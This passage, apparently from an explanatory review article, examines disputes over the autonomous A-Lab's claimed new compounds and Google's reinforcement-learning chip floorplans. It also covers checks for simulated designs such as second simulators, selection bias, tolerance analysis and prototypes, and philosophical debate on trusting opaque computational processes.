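Σ *w*ᵢ (measuredᵢ − calculatedᵢ)²

as small as possible, where *i* runs over the points of the scan and *w*ᵢ is the weight of each point.

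This procedure improves the candidate it starts from but does not look for others. A good fit therefore means little until someone has also tried the known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients. The total misfit also does not distinguish between kinds of error. A peak that the candidate cannot produce may add no more to the total than a few peaks of slightly the wrong shape, although the missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong.

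In the A-Lab, a neural network proposed which compounds a sample contained, and a second program did the refinement. Because the A-Lab had no experimental pattern for a target, the network learned to recognise it from a pattern simulated using the Materials Project's predicted structure. An error in that structure could therefore carry over into the check.

### Atoms that share their places

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after the article appeared. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to fully analyze the published patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

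Their most frequent objection concerns disorder. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom share one set of positions at random. Crystallographers describe each of these positions as, for example, three quarters magnesium and one quarter nickel. The standard quantum calculations cannot handle a fraction of an atom, so the Materials Project lists every compound with a whole atom in each position, in a regular pattern. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. An ordered version could count as a new compound only if somebody showed that its atoms were in order.

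In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium alternate with layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel. This sequence repeats every 4.20 ångströms. For a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula gives θ ≈ 10.6°, which corresponds to a peak at twice that angle, about 21.1°, on the scan. If the metals mix at random, all the layers are the same on average, and reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at that angle. The measured scan has no peak there.

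Leeman and colleagues also checked the composition. The repeat distance of a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide lies between those of the pure oxides, roughly in proportion to the amounts. For one quarter nickel, it should be

0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.1718 ≈ 4.203 ångströms,

which matches the value in the A-Lab team's own file. The sample seems to have had the intended composition, but it was a mixture of two oxides that chemists had studied for many years. In this case, people had also reground and reheated the robots' product.

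For other targets, X-rays can hardly distinguish the ordered and disordered forms. Both forms of MgTi₂NiO₆ have peaks at the same angles, and the heights differ only slightly. Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern with the known disordered form and 2% nickel oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order would produce an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

They also found simpler mistakes. The sample that should have been Ba₂ZrSnO₆ gave several strong peaks that the team's model did not account for. A mixture of four known substances accounted for all of them. Two of the four were unreacted starting materials, which by their estimate made up about a third of the sample.

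Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems into four types. They counted 43 claimed compounds, the original 41 plus two made with human help. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product. The table covers the other 36, some of which had more than one problem.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to show anything | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
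| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| Somebody had already reported the compound | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these problems. Leeman and colleagues found significant faults in 42 of the 43 overall. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of the 58 targets it attempted (5%), but other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

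Their verdict combines two kinds of evidence. For Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak counts against the ordered compound. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the measurement is inconclusive, and they prefer the known compound because a claim of novelty needs positive evidence. That rule is reasonable, but it shows only that the discovery is unproven. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not work out a full alternative fit for every compound, and they say their fits could be improved.

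### The reply and the correction

Ceder, one of the two leaders of the A-Lab team, replied to Palgrave's first objections on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented additional data to support the syntheses and agreed that a person could do a better refinement. He wrote that the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a fair defence of the robots, but it does not support the claim of novelty, which depended on the quality of the refinement. In the same article, Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, considered the approach worthy of a leading journal, but said that a knowledgeable person would have to determine what such a laboratory had made until software could allow for mixed positions.

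*Nature* did not publish a formal correction until 2026. In *Author Correction*, the team says it had used "novel" to mean new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. It removed the word from the title and dropped one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, that had been in the training data by mistake. Leeman and colleagues had traced a disordered version of this compound to a 1970 report.

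The team then refined the patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis. Of the 40 remaining successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive from X-rays alone. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. The critics' table also covers 36 compounds, but this is a coincidence, since the critics arrived at that number differently.

The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. Under this definition, the critics' most frequent objection no longer rules out a success. The article also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. However, a one-line summary with the PubMed Central copy still says that the A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds.

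The definition explains only part of the gap between 36 successes and three, because the critics had also called half of the fits in their table meaningless. The correction is probably the better evidence on whether the samples contained the targets in the broader sense, because the team had the original measurements and says that in each of the 36 cases only a fit that includes the target is satisfactory. The critics' main objection on novelty stands. People also had to redo the work to establish how often the software had been right.

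### How Google's program arranges a chip

In the second dispute, over chip floorplans, the final check is less controversial. A modern chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and many more small logic cells. Someone has to decide where the macros go before software can connect everything. A bad arrangement makes wires longer, uses more power and can delay signals enough that the chip has to run more slowly. Ariane, an open processor design that both sides use as a test, has 133 macros and roughly 100,000 cells.

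In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google claimed that their program produces layouts in under six hours that are "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat a university group's placement program, RePlAce, and simulated annealing, a search method that engineers have used for decades.

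The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error from a reward. It divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Another routine then positions the small cells in clusters, and the program receives its reward. Working out the true quality of each layout would take too long, so the reward depends on a substitute, which should be small:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

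Density measures crowding of the components, and congestion measures crowding of the wires.

In 2022, other researchers at Google claimed that a well-made annealing program does better than the method published in *Nature*. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the *Nature* results from outside Google in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which they have since revised to cover developments up to November 2025. In 2024, Igor Markov compared the *Nature* results with these two lines of work in a critical review for *Communications of the ACM*.

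### The older methods and the human experts

Simulated annealing starts with some layout and changes it at random, for example by swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement. It also keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/*T*),

where the "temperature" *T* falls during the run. In Cheng and colleagues' version, *T* starts at 0.005, so a change that raises the cost by 0.005 initially has a 37% chance of surviving. Later, such changes almost never survive. Accepting some of them early keeps the search from settling on the first mediocre layout it finds.

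The researchers ran 80 such searches in parallel. Nine times during each run, they replaced all the other layouts with copies of the eight best. This improved the proxy cost by up to 26% over their own earlier annealing program, with a quarter as many processor threads. The strength of a baseline can therefore depend heavily on how much work researchers put into it, which is why Krenn's group had retuned Voyager for each frequency band.

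After a method had placed the macros, commercial software placed the cells and routed the wires. The results for BlackParrot, a larger processor with 220 macros, show why the choice of measure matters. The timing column gives the total time by which late signals miss their clock deadlines.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Total delay | Computing, in CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's program, no pre-training | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 1,203 ns | 19,068 |
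| Google's program, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | none given (under 12 hours' work) |

Annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst timing, while the human expert had the reverse. To further test how well proxy cost predicts final results, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good layouts of Ariane by both. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wirelength and 0.05 for the worst single delay. If one picks two of these layouts at random, the one with the lower proxy cost has shorter wires about 70% of the time, but it has the better worst delay only about 53% of the time, which is barely above chance. This is a problem for Google's program because it learns from the proxy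 cost. It also means that annealing's good proxy cost is weak evidence of a good finished chip.

Annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's pre-trained program in six of nine combinations of design and manufacturing technology, and shorter wires in seven. Google's program had less total delay in six, according to the researchers' summary, but the values in their table seem to show only five. On the two larger designs, human experts had better final results than Google's program in five of six cases.

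The comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers prepared each circuit with a tool that already had the Cadence program's layout, which may have favoured that program. Cheng and Kahng also helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google said it had beaten. Their human experts came from IBM, ETH Zurich and the University of California San Diego, and worked on open designs, so the results do not show how Google's program compares with its engineers on its own chips.

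### Google's objections

*Nature* published an addendum in 2024 in which Google's researchers clarified their methods and results. They also released an updated program, now called AlphaChip, with weights pre-trained on 20 blocks of Google's own processors. Later that year, Goldie and colleagues answered their critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*. According to Cheng and colleagues, the reply objected that the 2023 study was not peer reviewed, skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, may not have finished its training runs, and used older chip technologies than Google had. Cheng and colleagues revised their tests to address most of these points.

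It was reasonable to ask for pre-training, which shortened the wires by about 31% in the BlackParrot example. On a version of Ariane enlarged four times, the program learned to place the macros only when it started from Google's pre-trained weights. Even then, annealing reached a slightly lower proxy cost (0.693 compared with 0.707) and took 10 hours instead of 189. Cheng and colleagues had some excuse for omitting pre-training at first, because Google had not released the scripts for it and Google's own documentation said that training from scratch gave comparable or better results on Ariane.

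They also gave the program more computing power than before, though still less than Google had used, with 8 graphics processors instead of 16 and 256 data-collecting processes instead of 512. Citing Google's publications, they argue that this slows training without worsening the layouts, and they doubled the suggested length of training. A test on Google's public version of Ariane, for which Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787, supports them. Their costs were slightly lower, and therefore better, at 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it.

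Their long running times do not by themselves refute the six-hour claim. Training on Ariane took about 36 hours, but they trained for twice the suggested length on equipment they estimate to be 2.6 times slower. Correcting for both gives about seven hours.

The newer evidence on starting placements favours Google. Before learning starts, its program uses cell positions from a commercial design tool to group the small cells into clusters. Critics suspected that the tool deserved some of the credit, and the 2023 study found wires up to 10% shorter when the program had such positions. That effect did not reappear when the same researchers revised their tests. Crude starting positions, such as all the cells in one corner, gave wires 3% to 7% shorter than the tool's positions did, though the researchers tested this on only one small design.

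They also tested two sets of 7-nanometre designs, and annealing still did better by most measures. They wanted to evaluate the original claim, so they left out a newer option in Google's software that combines reinforcement learning with another group's placement method. Their results therefore do not show how well the best current version of AlphaChip performs.

### The comparison that outsiders cannot repeat

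Neither the data nor the code promised in the *Nature* article was fully available by November 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues. Google has published much of the program, but two parts, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, are available only in compiled form, so the critics had to write their own versions. Of Google's test designs, only Ariane is public. Nobody outside the company can run the program on the processor blocks in the original comparison or see how good the human layouts of those blocks were.

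The A-Lab team had published its X-ray patterns, so critics could find the errors within weeks and reviewers could later check a correction. Critics of Google's program can show that other methods do better on public designs. That makes it hard to believe that the program is better in general, but the critics cannot show that it did worse than Google's engineers in 2021.

The disagreement seems to have continued into 2026. *PPAPlace* (2026) presents a different approach to placement and cites Markov's critique. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) cites both the addendum and Google's reply, but its title suggests that expert-level placement is still a goal.

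## The checks compared: what each one can show

Cheng and colleagues tested Google's claim by rerunning its program and tuning its rivals as hard as they could. The teams behind the other designs relied on different checks, and each kind of check catches only certain errors. A careful group could apply them in roughly this order, so that calculations weed out bad designs before anyone pays for hardware:

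1. Recompute the design on a finer grid.
2. Recompute it with a second, independent simulator.
3. Add the physics that the search left out.
4. Run a tolerance analysis.
5. Remove parts one at a time.
6. Retune the baseline.
7. Try the program on a problem with a known answer.
8. Build a prototype.
9. Have a second laboratory build another one.

XLuminA, a program from Krenn's group that designs microscopes in simulation, illustrates several of these checks. *Automated discovery of experimental designs in super-resolution microscopy with XLuminA* (Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues, 2024) describes three known techniques that the program rediscovered and one design that seems to be new.

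### Finer grids and second simulators

A simulator computes a design's behaviour at a limited number of points, so a search can produce designs that work well only at those points, as Urania's narrow resonances showed. The 100 test frequencies that Feng and colleagues use are almost 6% apart. Catching every resonance whose width is a thousandth of its frequency would take steps of about 0.1%, or some 5,500 points. Checking a finished design takes far fewer extra calculations, because the search did not optimise performance between the test frequencies. If a detector relies on resonances at those frequencies, its noise will be much higher at the 99 midpoints between them.

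XLuminA simulates light on a grid of pixels. Its main optical components are phase masks, which delay the light by a different amount at each pixel. The simulator carries light from one component to the next with Fourier transforms, which are accurate only if the pixels are small enough. Many of the masks it found look like random speckle, and a coarse grid is most likely to give wrong answers for such fine detail. Splitting every pixel into four and repeating the calculation would test for this error and take little computation.

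A second simulator that works differently can reveal a mistake in the first one's equations, which rerunning the first on a finer grid can't do because both runs use the same equations. *A Polarization-Decomposed Method for Simulating Inhomogeneous Birefringence in Laser-Interferometric Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) lists several alternatives to Finesse. Finesse describes a beam as a sum of standard shapes, whereas the programs SIS and OSCAR calculate the light field with Fourier transforms. Their agreement with Finesse on one of Urania's designs would be better evidence than Differometor's, because Differometor follows Finesse closely. Comparing XLuminA with Diffractio, an older optics program, would also prove little, because Rodríguez and colleagues adapted some of XLuminA's code from Diffractio.

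*Bidirectional Internal Squeezing for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) checks a human-designed detector scheme with three calculations. The researchers derived a formula for the quantum noise, then used Finesse to check it on a more realistic layout. Both calculations ignored beam shape, so they used a third, based on GWINC, to see what happens when the beam does not fit the cavities perfectly. The first two could have agreed and still been wrong about a real beam, as any two simulators can if they omit the same physics.

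### Why the best candidate looks too good

A second simulator is also useful because a search picks its winner by the simulator's own score. Suppose a program compares 1,000 candidates and none is really better than the baseline. The simulator is right on average, but for each candidate it makes a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The winner will therefore appear to be better by

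3.24 × 5% ≈ 16%.

The best of 100 candidates would typically look about 13% better by luck, and the best of a million would look 24% better. A single candidate would have about one chance in 1,700 of looking 16% better by luck.

James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, published in Management Science in 2006. They showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average disappoint, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy is to shrink the estimates towards what one expected beforehand. If the candidates' true gains vary around zero with standard deviation τ and the errors have standard deviation σ, both on bell curves, the expected true gain of the winner is

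[τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × apparent gain.

Suppose the candidates' true quality and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 5% (τ and σ, respectively). The top-scoring of 1,000 candidates then looks about 23% better than the average candidate but is really about 11% better. If τ is 10% and σ is still 5%, it looks 36% better and is really 29% better. Selection bias is therefore most serious when the candidates are nearly equal in quality.

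The 16% figure assumes that the simulator's errors are independent across candidates. Candidates from one search often resemble each other, so the simulator tends to make similar errors about them. If the errors for each pair of candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about 11%. But a shared error can also favour all the candidates over the baseline, and comparing the candidates with each other won't reveal it.

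A gradient search can make the bias worse because it adjusts each design in whatever direction raises the score, even if only the error grows. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues compare their search to methods that generate adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until a neural network misjudges them. Their detectors are especially prone to such errors because changing one parameter can alter the result by up to ten orders of magnitude.

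A fresh evaluation removes the bias if its errors are independent of the first ones. The winner's new error is then zero on average, so in the original example the average gain falls from 16% to zero. Running the same simulator again doesn't help if it gives the same answer every time. A second simulator whose errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8 with the first would still show a gain of about 13%. The bias also returns if the group uses the new scores to choose again. If it re-evaluates 50 equally good finalists and announces the one with the highest new score, that score is too high by about 11%.

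Random errors of this size cannot explain Urania's best result, an average gain of 4.1 over the retuned Voyager. Finesse would typically have to be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 for the best of 1,000 equally good designs to look that good by luck. Errors that shift the results for many designs in the same direction, such as missing thermal noise, are a greater danger to Urania's result. Evolved antennas and radio chips also come from searches that try very many candidates, but engineers then measure the winner on hardware, which is a fresh evaluation.

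### Missing physics and imperfect parts

Researchers can often name the effects that a simulator omits, and they can add some of them after the search. For example, *A matter of perspective* (2025) shows the uneven surface of a mirror from a current gravitational wave detector, which distorts the reflected beam. The simulator Finesse can include such a surface, but it computes a steady state, so it is mainly suited to instruments that change slowly and respond in proportion to a disturbance.

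*Expanding the Quantum-Limited Gravitational-Wave Detection Horizon* (2025) adds the effects of heat to a simulation of LIGO. As the laser power rises, LIGO's mirrors absorb some of the light and bend slightly, so the beam no longer fits the cavities. The researchers use a separate program to calculate how much each mirror bends. They scale the result to the current power, put the bent mirrors into Finesse, and retune the system that corrects their shape. Then they raise the power and repeat. Their simulation also keeps the mirrors the right distances apart using the same kinds of signals as LIGO. Urania's designs would need this sort of study, particularly those in which intense light falls on 10-gram mirrors.

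This check rules out failure only from the effects that somebody adds, and only if the added model is accurate enough, so an effect that nobody thought of could still make the design fail. Thompson and Layzell tried several explanations for the memory in their evolved circuit, and none of them worked.

Tolerance analysis covers a different risk, that the physics is right but the parts are slightly inaccurate. For a parameter that the program has tuned to its best value, a small error ε usually reduces performance by about *c* × ε², where *c* depends on the design. Making a part ten times more accurately therefore cuts the loss to about a hundredth. The rule fails for a parameter at the edge of its allowed range, such as a cavity already at its minimum length, because the loss can grow in direct proportion to the error.

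Krenn and colleagues tested the tolerances of their simplified detectors after the search. *Automated discovery of large-scale, noise-robust experimental designs in super-resolution microscopy*, a workshop paper on XLuminA, instead adds new random errors at every step of the search, so a design that works only with perfect parts rarely gets a good score. Both methods test only the deviations that people include. For example, if the simulation leaves out ambient temperature, neither method will show that a design like Thompson's is sensitive to it.

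### Removing parts and retuning the baseline

Removing parts one at a time shows which parts a design needs, so people don't invent a purpose for a part that has none, like the extra crystals in the Dyck-state setups. This check can mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone changes nothing even though the design needs one of them. A program that removes parts in sequence without putting them back avoids this mistake, because the second part becomes essential once the first is gone.

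Small losses can also add up. If a program accepts any removal that costs less than 1% of the performance, 50 removals could leave

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

or 61% of the original performance. The program should therefore compare each version with the original design as well as the previous one. Thompson had a similar difficulty with the cells in one corner of his chip.

This kind of simplification makes only part of XLuminA's new microscope easier to understand. Its light meets four of the template's nine beamsplitters on the way to the chosen detector. Two of the four reflect practically all the light and one transmits practically all of it, so only one really divides the beam. The resulting layout is easy to draw, but the speckled masks still contain about 4 million adjustable values, and removing beamsplitters doesn't make those easier to interpret.

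Retuning the baseline, as Krenn's group did with Voyager, shows how much of an improvement comes from the new layout rather than from better settings. It doesn't show whether the new layout beats human designs that were left out of the comparison.

The choice of baseline also affects claims about speed. Rodríguez and colleagues report that XLuminA optimises a test design about 21,000 times faster than standard methods. In that comparison, XLuminA ran on a graphics processor and calculated gradients automatically, while the standard search ran on an ordinary processor and estimated gradients by changing one parameter at a time. When XLuminA and Diffractio ran only the light simulation on an ordinary processor, XLuminA was 2 to 2.5 times faster. The larger figure is useful to someone who wants to search for designs, but it does not measure the speed of the simulator alone.

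### Three known microscopes and a new one

A known-answer test checks the search program, so a group can run the test before looking for new designs. If the program misses a good design that people already know, it may miss unknown ones too. Researchers ran three such tests on XLuminA, and the amount of help they gave it varied a good deal.

The first target was a magnifier, which normally consists of two lenses. The other two were super-resolution techniques, which show details smaller than a light microscope's usual limit of about 250 nanometres. The second target was STED microscopy, which Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed in 1994. One laser beam makes dye in the sample glow, and a second, doughnut-shaped beam suppresses the normal glow everywhere except in the middle, so the remaining light comes from a spot smaller than either beam could produce alone. The third, from work by Dorn,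 Quabis and Leuchs in 2003, focuses light with a special polarisation to an unusually sharp spot.

For the magnifier, XLuminA trained on 18,000 pairs of images. For the super-resolution techniques it used a template in which adjustable beamsplitters can switch light paths on or off, and its score rewarded small, bright spots:

loss = area of the bright spot / total light within it.

| Target | What the program had to choose | Result |
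|---|---|---|
| Magnifier | Two masks and three distances | Inverted and doubled new images |
| STED, masks supplied | Paths and settings, 25 parameters | Made the doughnut with the original STED mask |
| STED, masks free | About 4 million parameters | Made a doughnut, and reshaped the other beam too |
| Sharp focus, masks supplied | Paths and settings, 25 parameters | Spot close to the original in size |
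| Sharp focus, masks free | About 6.2 million parameters | A different beam shape with a larger spot |

Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *10,000 times faster than traditional methods* (2024) says that the program independently rediscovered all three. That description is generous for the tests with supplied masks, because the virtual optical table already included the spiral mask that turns a beam into a doughnut. The program had to find the right light path through the mask, which is a fair test of whether it can choose a topology but a weak test of whether it could have invented STED. The tests with free masks are more demanding.

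XLuminA rediscovered what the textbook magnifier does more than how it is laid out. In the textbook version, the distance between the lenses equals the sum of the two outer distances, which would be 17.7 centimetres for XLuminA's values, but XLuminA put its two masks 5.5 centimetres apart. The training score was based only on brightness, and other spacings can also produce a magnified image. The design worked on a triangle and on the Max Planck Society's logo, neither of which resembles the circles, rectangles and rings in the training images.

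The last row of the table is the most informative because the program did worse there than a known design on the measure it was trying to improve. Its spot was larger than the one from 2003, although it avoided the faint side lobes of light that can spoil an image. Rodríguez and colleagues call the performance similar and acknowledge that a search over millions of parameters will generally not find the best solution. In *XLuminA*, an earlier version of the work, Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues (2023) also mention searches for a STED mask that ended in noisy patterns and produced no doughnut. Known-answer tests are good for counting such failures because people know what the program should have found.

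For the new design, the researchers gave the program the same kind of template and asked for the smallest spot. They put the number of layouts in their full template at 2 × 10²⁰, counting each mask and wave plate as either on or off, but the formula they print, 3⁹ × 2⁴⁸ × 2²⁴, comes to about 9 × 10²⁵. The new design came from a smaller version of the template with about 10 million layouts. It combines the two super-resolution techniques by using one doughnut-shaped beam, as in STED, and another with an unusually sharp focus. Rodríguez and colleagues know of no earlier description of this combination, and report a spot 9.45% smaller than those of both references.

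The researchers measure the spot by its area, but resolution depends on its width, which fell by only about 5% if the spot shrank equally in both directions. They argue that even a small improvement over an established technique points to physics that people can learn from. That argument requires a fair baseline and a simulator whose errors are smaller than the improvement, and there are reasons to doubt both.

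The comparison between the new layout and ordinary STED depends partly on the power of the doughnut beam. In earlier tests, the width of a STED spot shrank with the square root of the ratio between the two beams' intensities, so its area shrank in proportion to the ratio. Ordinary STED could therefore match the 9.45% reduction in spot area with about 10% more power in the doughnut beam. The comparison shows an advantage for the new layout only if both designs use the same power and are equally well tuned.

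The model of the dye may also favour the new design. With perfect suppression, the simulator computes the light from each point as

*E* × e^(−*D*/*E*),

where *E* is the strength of the beam that excites the dye and *D* that of the doughnut. In a real sample, the suppression depends mainly on *D* compared with a fixed property of the dye. Dividing by *E* gives extra credit to a sharper exciting beam. Take a point near the edge of the spot where *D* is 0.5, and suppose that a sharper beam lowers *E* from 0.5 to 0.4. The formula then gives 38% less light from that point. With a fixed value of 0.5 in place of the *E* in the exponent, the reduction is 20%. Since the new design's advantage comes from its sharper exciting beam, part of the 9.45% could come from this simplification. Recomputing both designs with a fuller model of the dye would settle it.

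Selection bias could also contribute, because Rodríguez and colleagues ran many optimisations and presented the best results. If ten designs were equally good, random errors of about 6% would be enough to make the best one look 9.45% better. They did simulate phase errors of 0.01 to 0.1 radians, misalignments of 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres, and beamsplitter errors of 1%, which makes it more believable that a laboratory could align the design. They ran their harshest test, with errors ten times larger, only on the magnifier.

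Neither the article nor the institute's announcement reports a laboratory version of the new microscope, and nobody seems to have published one since. The researchers describe the result as interesting "regardless of its physical realizability". An optics laboratory could probably test the main idea by replacing the excitation beam of an existing STED microscope with a sharper one, which would take far less equipment than a gravitational wave detector needs.

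### A prototype and a second laboratory

Testing a prototype includes effects that nobody simulated, but it can't show by itself that the design works for the reason people give. Somebody also has to interpret the measurements correctly, which was the difficulty with the A-Lab's X-ray patterns.

A single working copy is also weak evidence that the next one will work. If a fraction *p* of all copies would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen copies all work is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one copy works, the failure rate could still be 95%, because that rate would produce a working copy one time in twenty. By the same one-in-twenty standard, ten working copies rule out failure rates above about 26%, and 30 rule out rates above about 10%. Testing that many copies is easy for a metal pattern on a chip, hard for a quantum optics experiment that takes weeks to align, and infeasible for an observatory.

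The copies should also differ in ways that might matter. Thirty circuits tested on Layzell's bench would all have shared a soldering iron. Testing in a second laboratory changes the building, instruments, suppliers and people's habits at once, so nobody has to guess which of these the design depends on. It won't reveal a problem that both laboratories share, such as faulty analysis software.

People use "independent repetition" to describe checks of differing strength. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's published data, which can expose a misreading but not a contaminated sample. Cheng and colleagues reran Google's method on other designs, which tests the method without repeating the original layouts. For an unexplained device, the strongest check is for outsiders to build the same design from its published description and measure it with their own equipment. None of the designs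 in the table below appears to have been checked this way.

The table favours striking designs, because those are the ones people write about. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists involved. Such a collection is good evidence of what can happen, but neither it nor this table can be used to estimate a rate of success or failure. A dash in the table means that nobody appears to have reported the step.

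| Case | Simulated | Built | Independently repeated | Explained | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melvin's three-level GHZ setup | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Research only |
| Melvin's (10, 6, 6) setup | Yes | — | — | Yes | Its principle, in later experiments |
| PyTheus's four-source design | Yes | Yes, in Nanjing | — | Yes | Research only |
| Larger PyTheus designs | Yes | — | — | Several | — |
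| Meta-design's two new rules | Yes, for small sizes | — | — | No | — |
| Urania's detectors | Yes | — | — | Three of them | — |
| XLuminA's new microscope | Yes | — | — | In outline | — |
| QuOptLab's edge coupler | Yes | Planned | — | Mostly | — |
| Thompson's circuit | Tried, without success | Yes | Worse on a second chip, same team | Partly | — |
| Layzell's oscillators | Mostly without success | Yes | — | A few | — |
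| Space Technology 5 antenna | Yes | Yes | — | Very little | Flew in 2006 |
| Princeton's metal patterns | Yes | Yes | — | Very little | Research only |
| Filter from Sweden and Britain | Yes | Yes | — | Partly | — |
| A-Lab's compounds | Stability only | 36 of 57, after correction | Data reanalysed | Not applicable | — |
| Google's chip floorplans | Yes | Yes, according to Google | Program rerun on public designs | — | Yes, according to Google |

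## Whether a design must be explained before it is accepted

How much an explanation matters seems to depend on what people want to do with the design. NASA flew an antenna although nobody could explain its bends. Physicists spent months explaining detector designs that have not been built. Philosophers of science have debated a closely related question about computer simulations and neural networks. Some argue that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. Others say that an idea's origin doesn't matter as long as people can justify the idea separately. Still others think scientists need explanations, at least for some purposes.

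### Reliable but opaque

In his work on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given moment if that person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for them ever to know all this. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, compare the process to an argument whose steps people would have to see and check. A computer may discard steps before anyone sees them, or perform more than anyone could check. A short program that prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who knows the machine's circuits, but most scientific simulations are opaque to everyone.

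The search that finds a machine-made design is separate from the simulator that evaluates it. Nobody can follow the 1.5 million CPU-hours of Urania's search, but nobody needs to, because anyone can recompute a finished design's sensitivity. The claim that the design works depends on the simulator. A result can also be unexplained without being opaque. Melvin's (10, 6, 6) setup was unexplained at first, even though people could read its formulas line by line.

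Durán and Formanek respond to opacity with computational reliabilism, which they adapt from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are mostly right. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

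In Goldman's version, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a checking procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it, though they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. This requirement matters in the dispute over Google's chip floorplans because Google's engineers may have good reasons to trust their program on Google's own chips, but outsiders cannot examine those reasons. The same belief could therefore be justified inside the company but not outside it.

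Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

- verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share;
- the past successes and failures of the methods used;
- expert judgement.

They consider expert judgement rather weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger, but they offer no way to measure the difference. They allow exceptions in fields such as climate science, where data are scarce and expert judgement has to count for more.

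They illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed groups linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the group model put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher. The researchers traced this difference to the group model's assumption that people within a group mix evenly. The predicted timing was more credible because both models produced it, and the difference in the share affected showed that the mixing assumption was worth checking.

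By these standards, engineers had good grounds for accepting the Space Technology 5 antenna. Its simulator used well-tested equations, and measurements in the chamber validated the result. Urania's designs have weaker support because Finesse's long record is mostly with layouts that people designed. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one area may be unreliable in another.

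Their account does not address the use of a simulator in a search. Suppose the simulator is right about 99% of layouts, and a program uses it to test 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are real improvements. If it approves all 10 and wrongly approves 1% of the rest, it approves about 110 candidates, and only 9% of them are real improvements. The numbers are invented, but they show that people should judge the search and the simulator by their combined record. Engineers have started to build such a record for antennas and radio chips by measuring the winning designs. Urania has no such record because nobody has built any of its new layouts.

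Reliability also depends on the type of claim. Reviewers confirmed 36 of the A-Lab's 40 remaining successes, so its software was right at least 90% of the time when it reported that a sample contained the target, if partly disordered versions of the target are counted. The laboratory's procedure was much less reliable for judging whether a compound was new.

### When the machine only suggests

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a neural network's opacity often does no harm. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. Another philosopher, Kathleen Creel, holds that scientists need transparency to explain results and detect artefacts. Duede agrees that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a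 finding. If they use the output only to decide where to look, he sees no need to understand how the network produced it.

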